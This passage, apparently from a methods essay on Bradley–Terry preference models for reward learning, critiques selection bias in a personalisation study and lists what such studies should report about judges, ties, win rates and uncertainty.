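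These gains are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best of 100 directions using the same test results they reported. Some categories had only a little over 80 test examples. At that size, even if all 100 directions were no better than chance, the best would score around 65%. The humour result is far above that, but some of the smaller improvements could be due to selection.

The directions mostly capture ways in which the answers differ, such as tone or length, and don't correspond to groups of people. Principal component analysis multiplies each difference by itself, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change the result, apart from an adjustment for the average difference. People's choices are therefore needed to show which directions matter. For a new user, Luo and colleagues use a small set of that person's comparisons and give more weight to directions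 with a lower Bradley–Terry loss. This could help researchers describe individual tastes, but only if they know who made each comparison.

### What a study should report

A study that uses Bradley–Terry scores should state whether it aims to predict what a reward model would learn or to describe how people choose. If it aims to describe people, readers also need:

- the exact question, instructions and answer options, including whether people could choose a tie or reject both answers;
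- who the judges were, how the researchers chose the pairs, and how many comparisons each pair and each judge contributed;
- the raw win rates for each pair, and the scores under at least two ways of counting ties;
- the result of the odds test wherever people compared all three pairs in a set of three answers;
- held-out log loss against a freer model, and a check of whether answers predicted to win 80% of the time actually did;
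- separate results for individual judges or groups, with repeated judgements where possible;
- margins of error that allow for several choices by the same person, and the number of comparisons whose removal would change the main conclusion.

Researchers who collect only one anonymous judgement per pair can't run the odds test or compare judges. They can still report which answers people chose and what a standard reward model learns from those choices, but they shouldn't present the gaps between the model's scores as measurements of how much people care.
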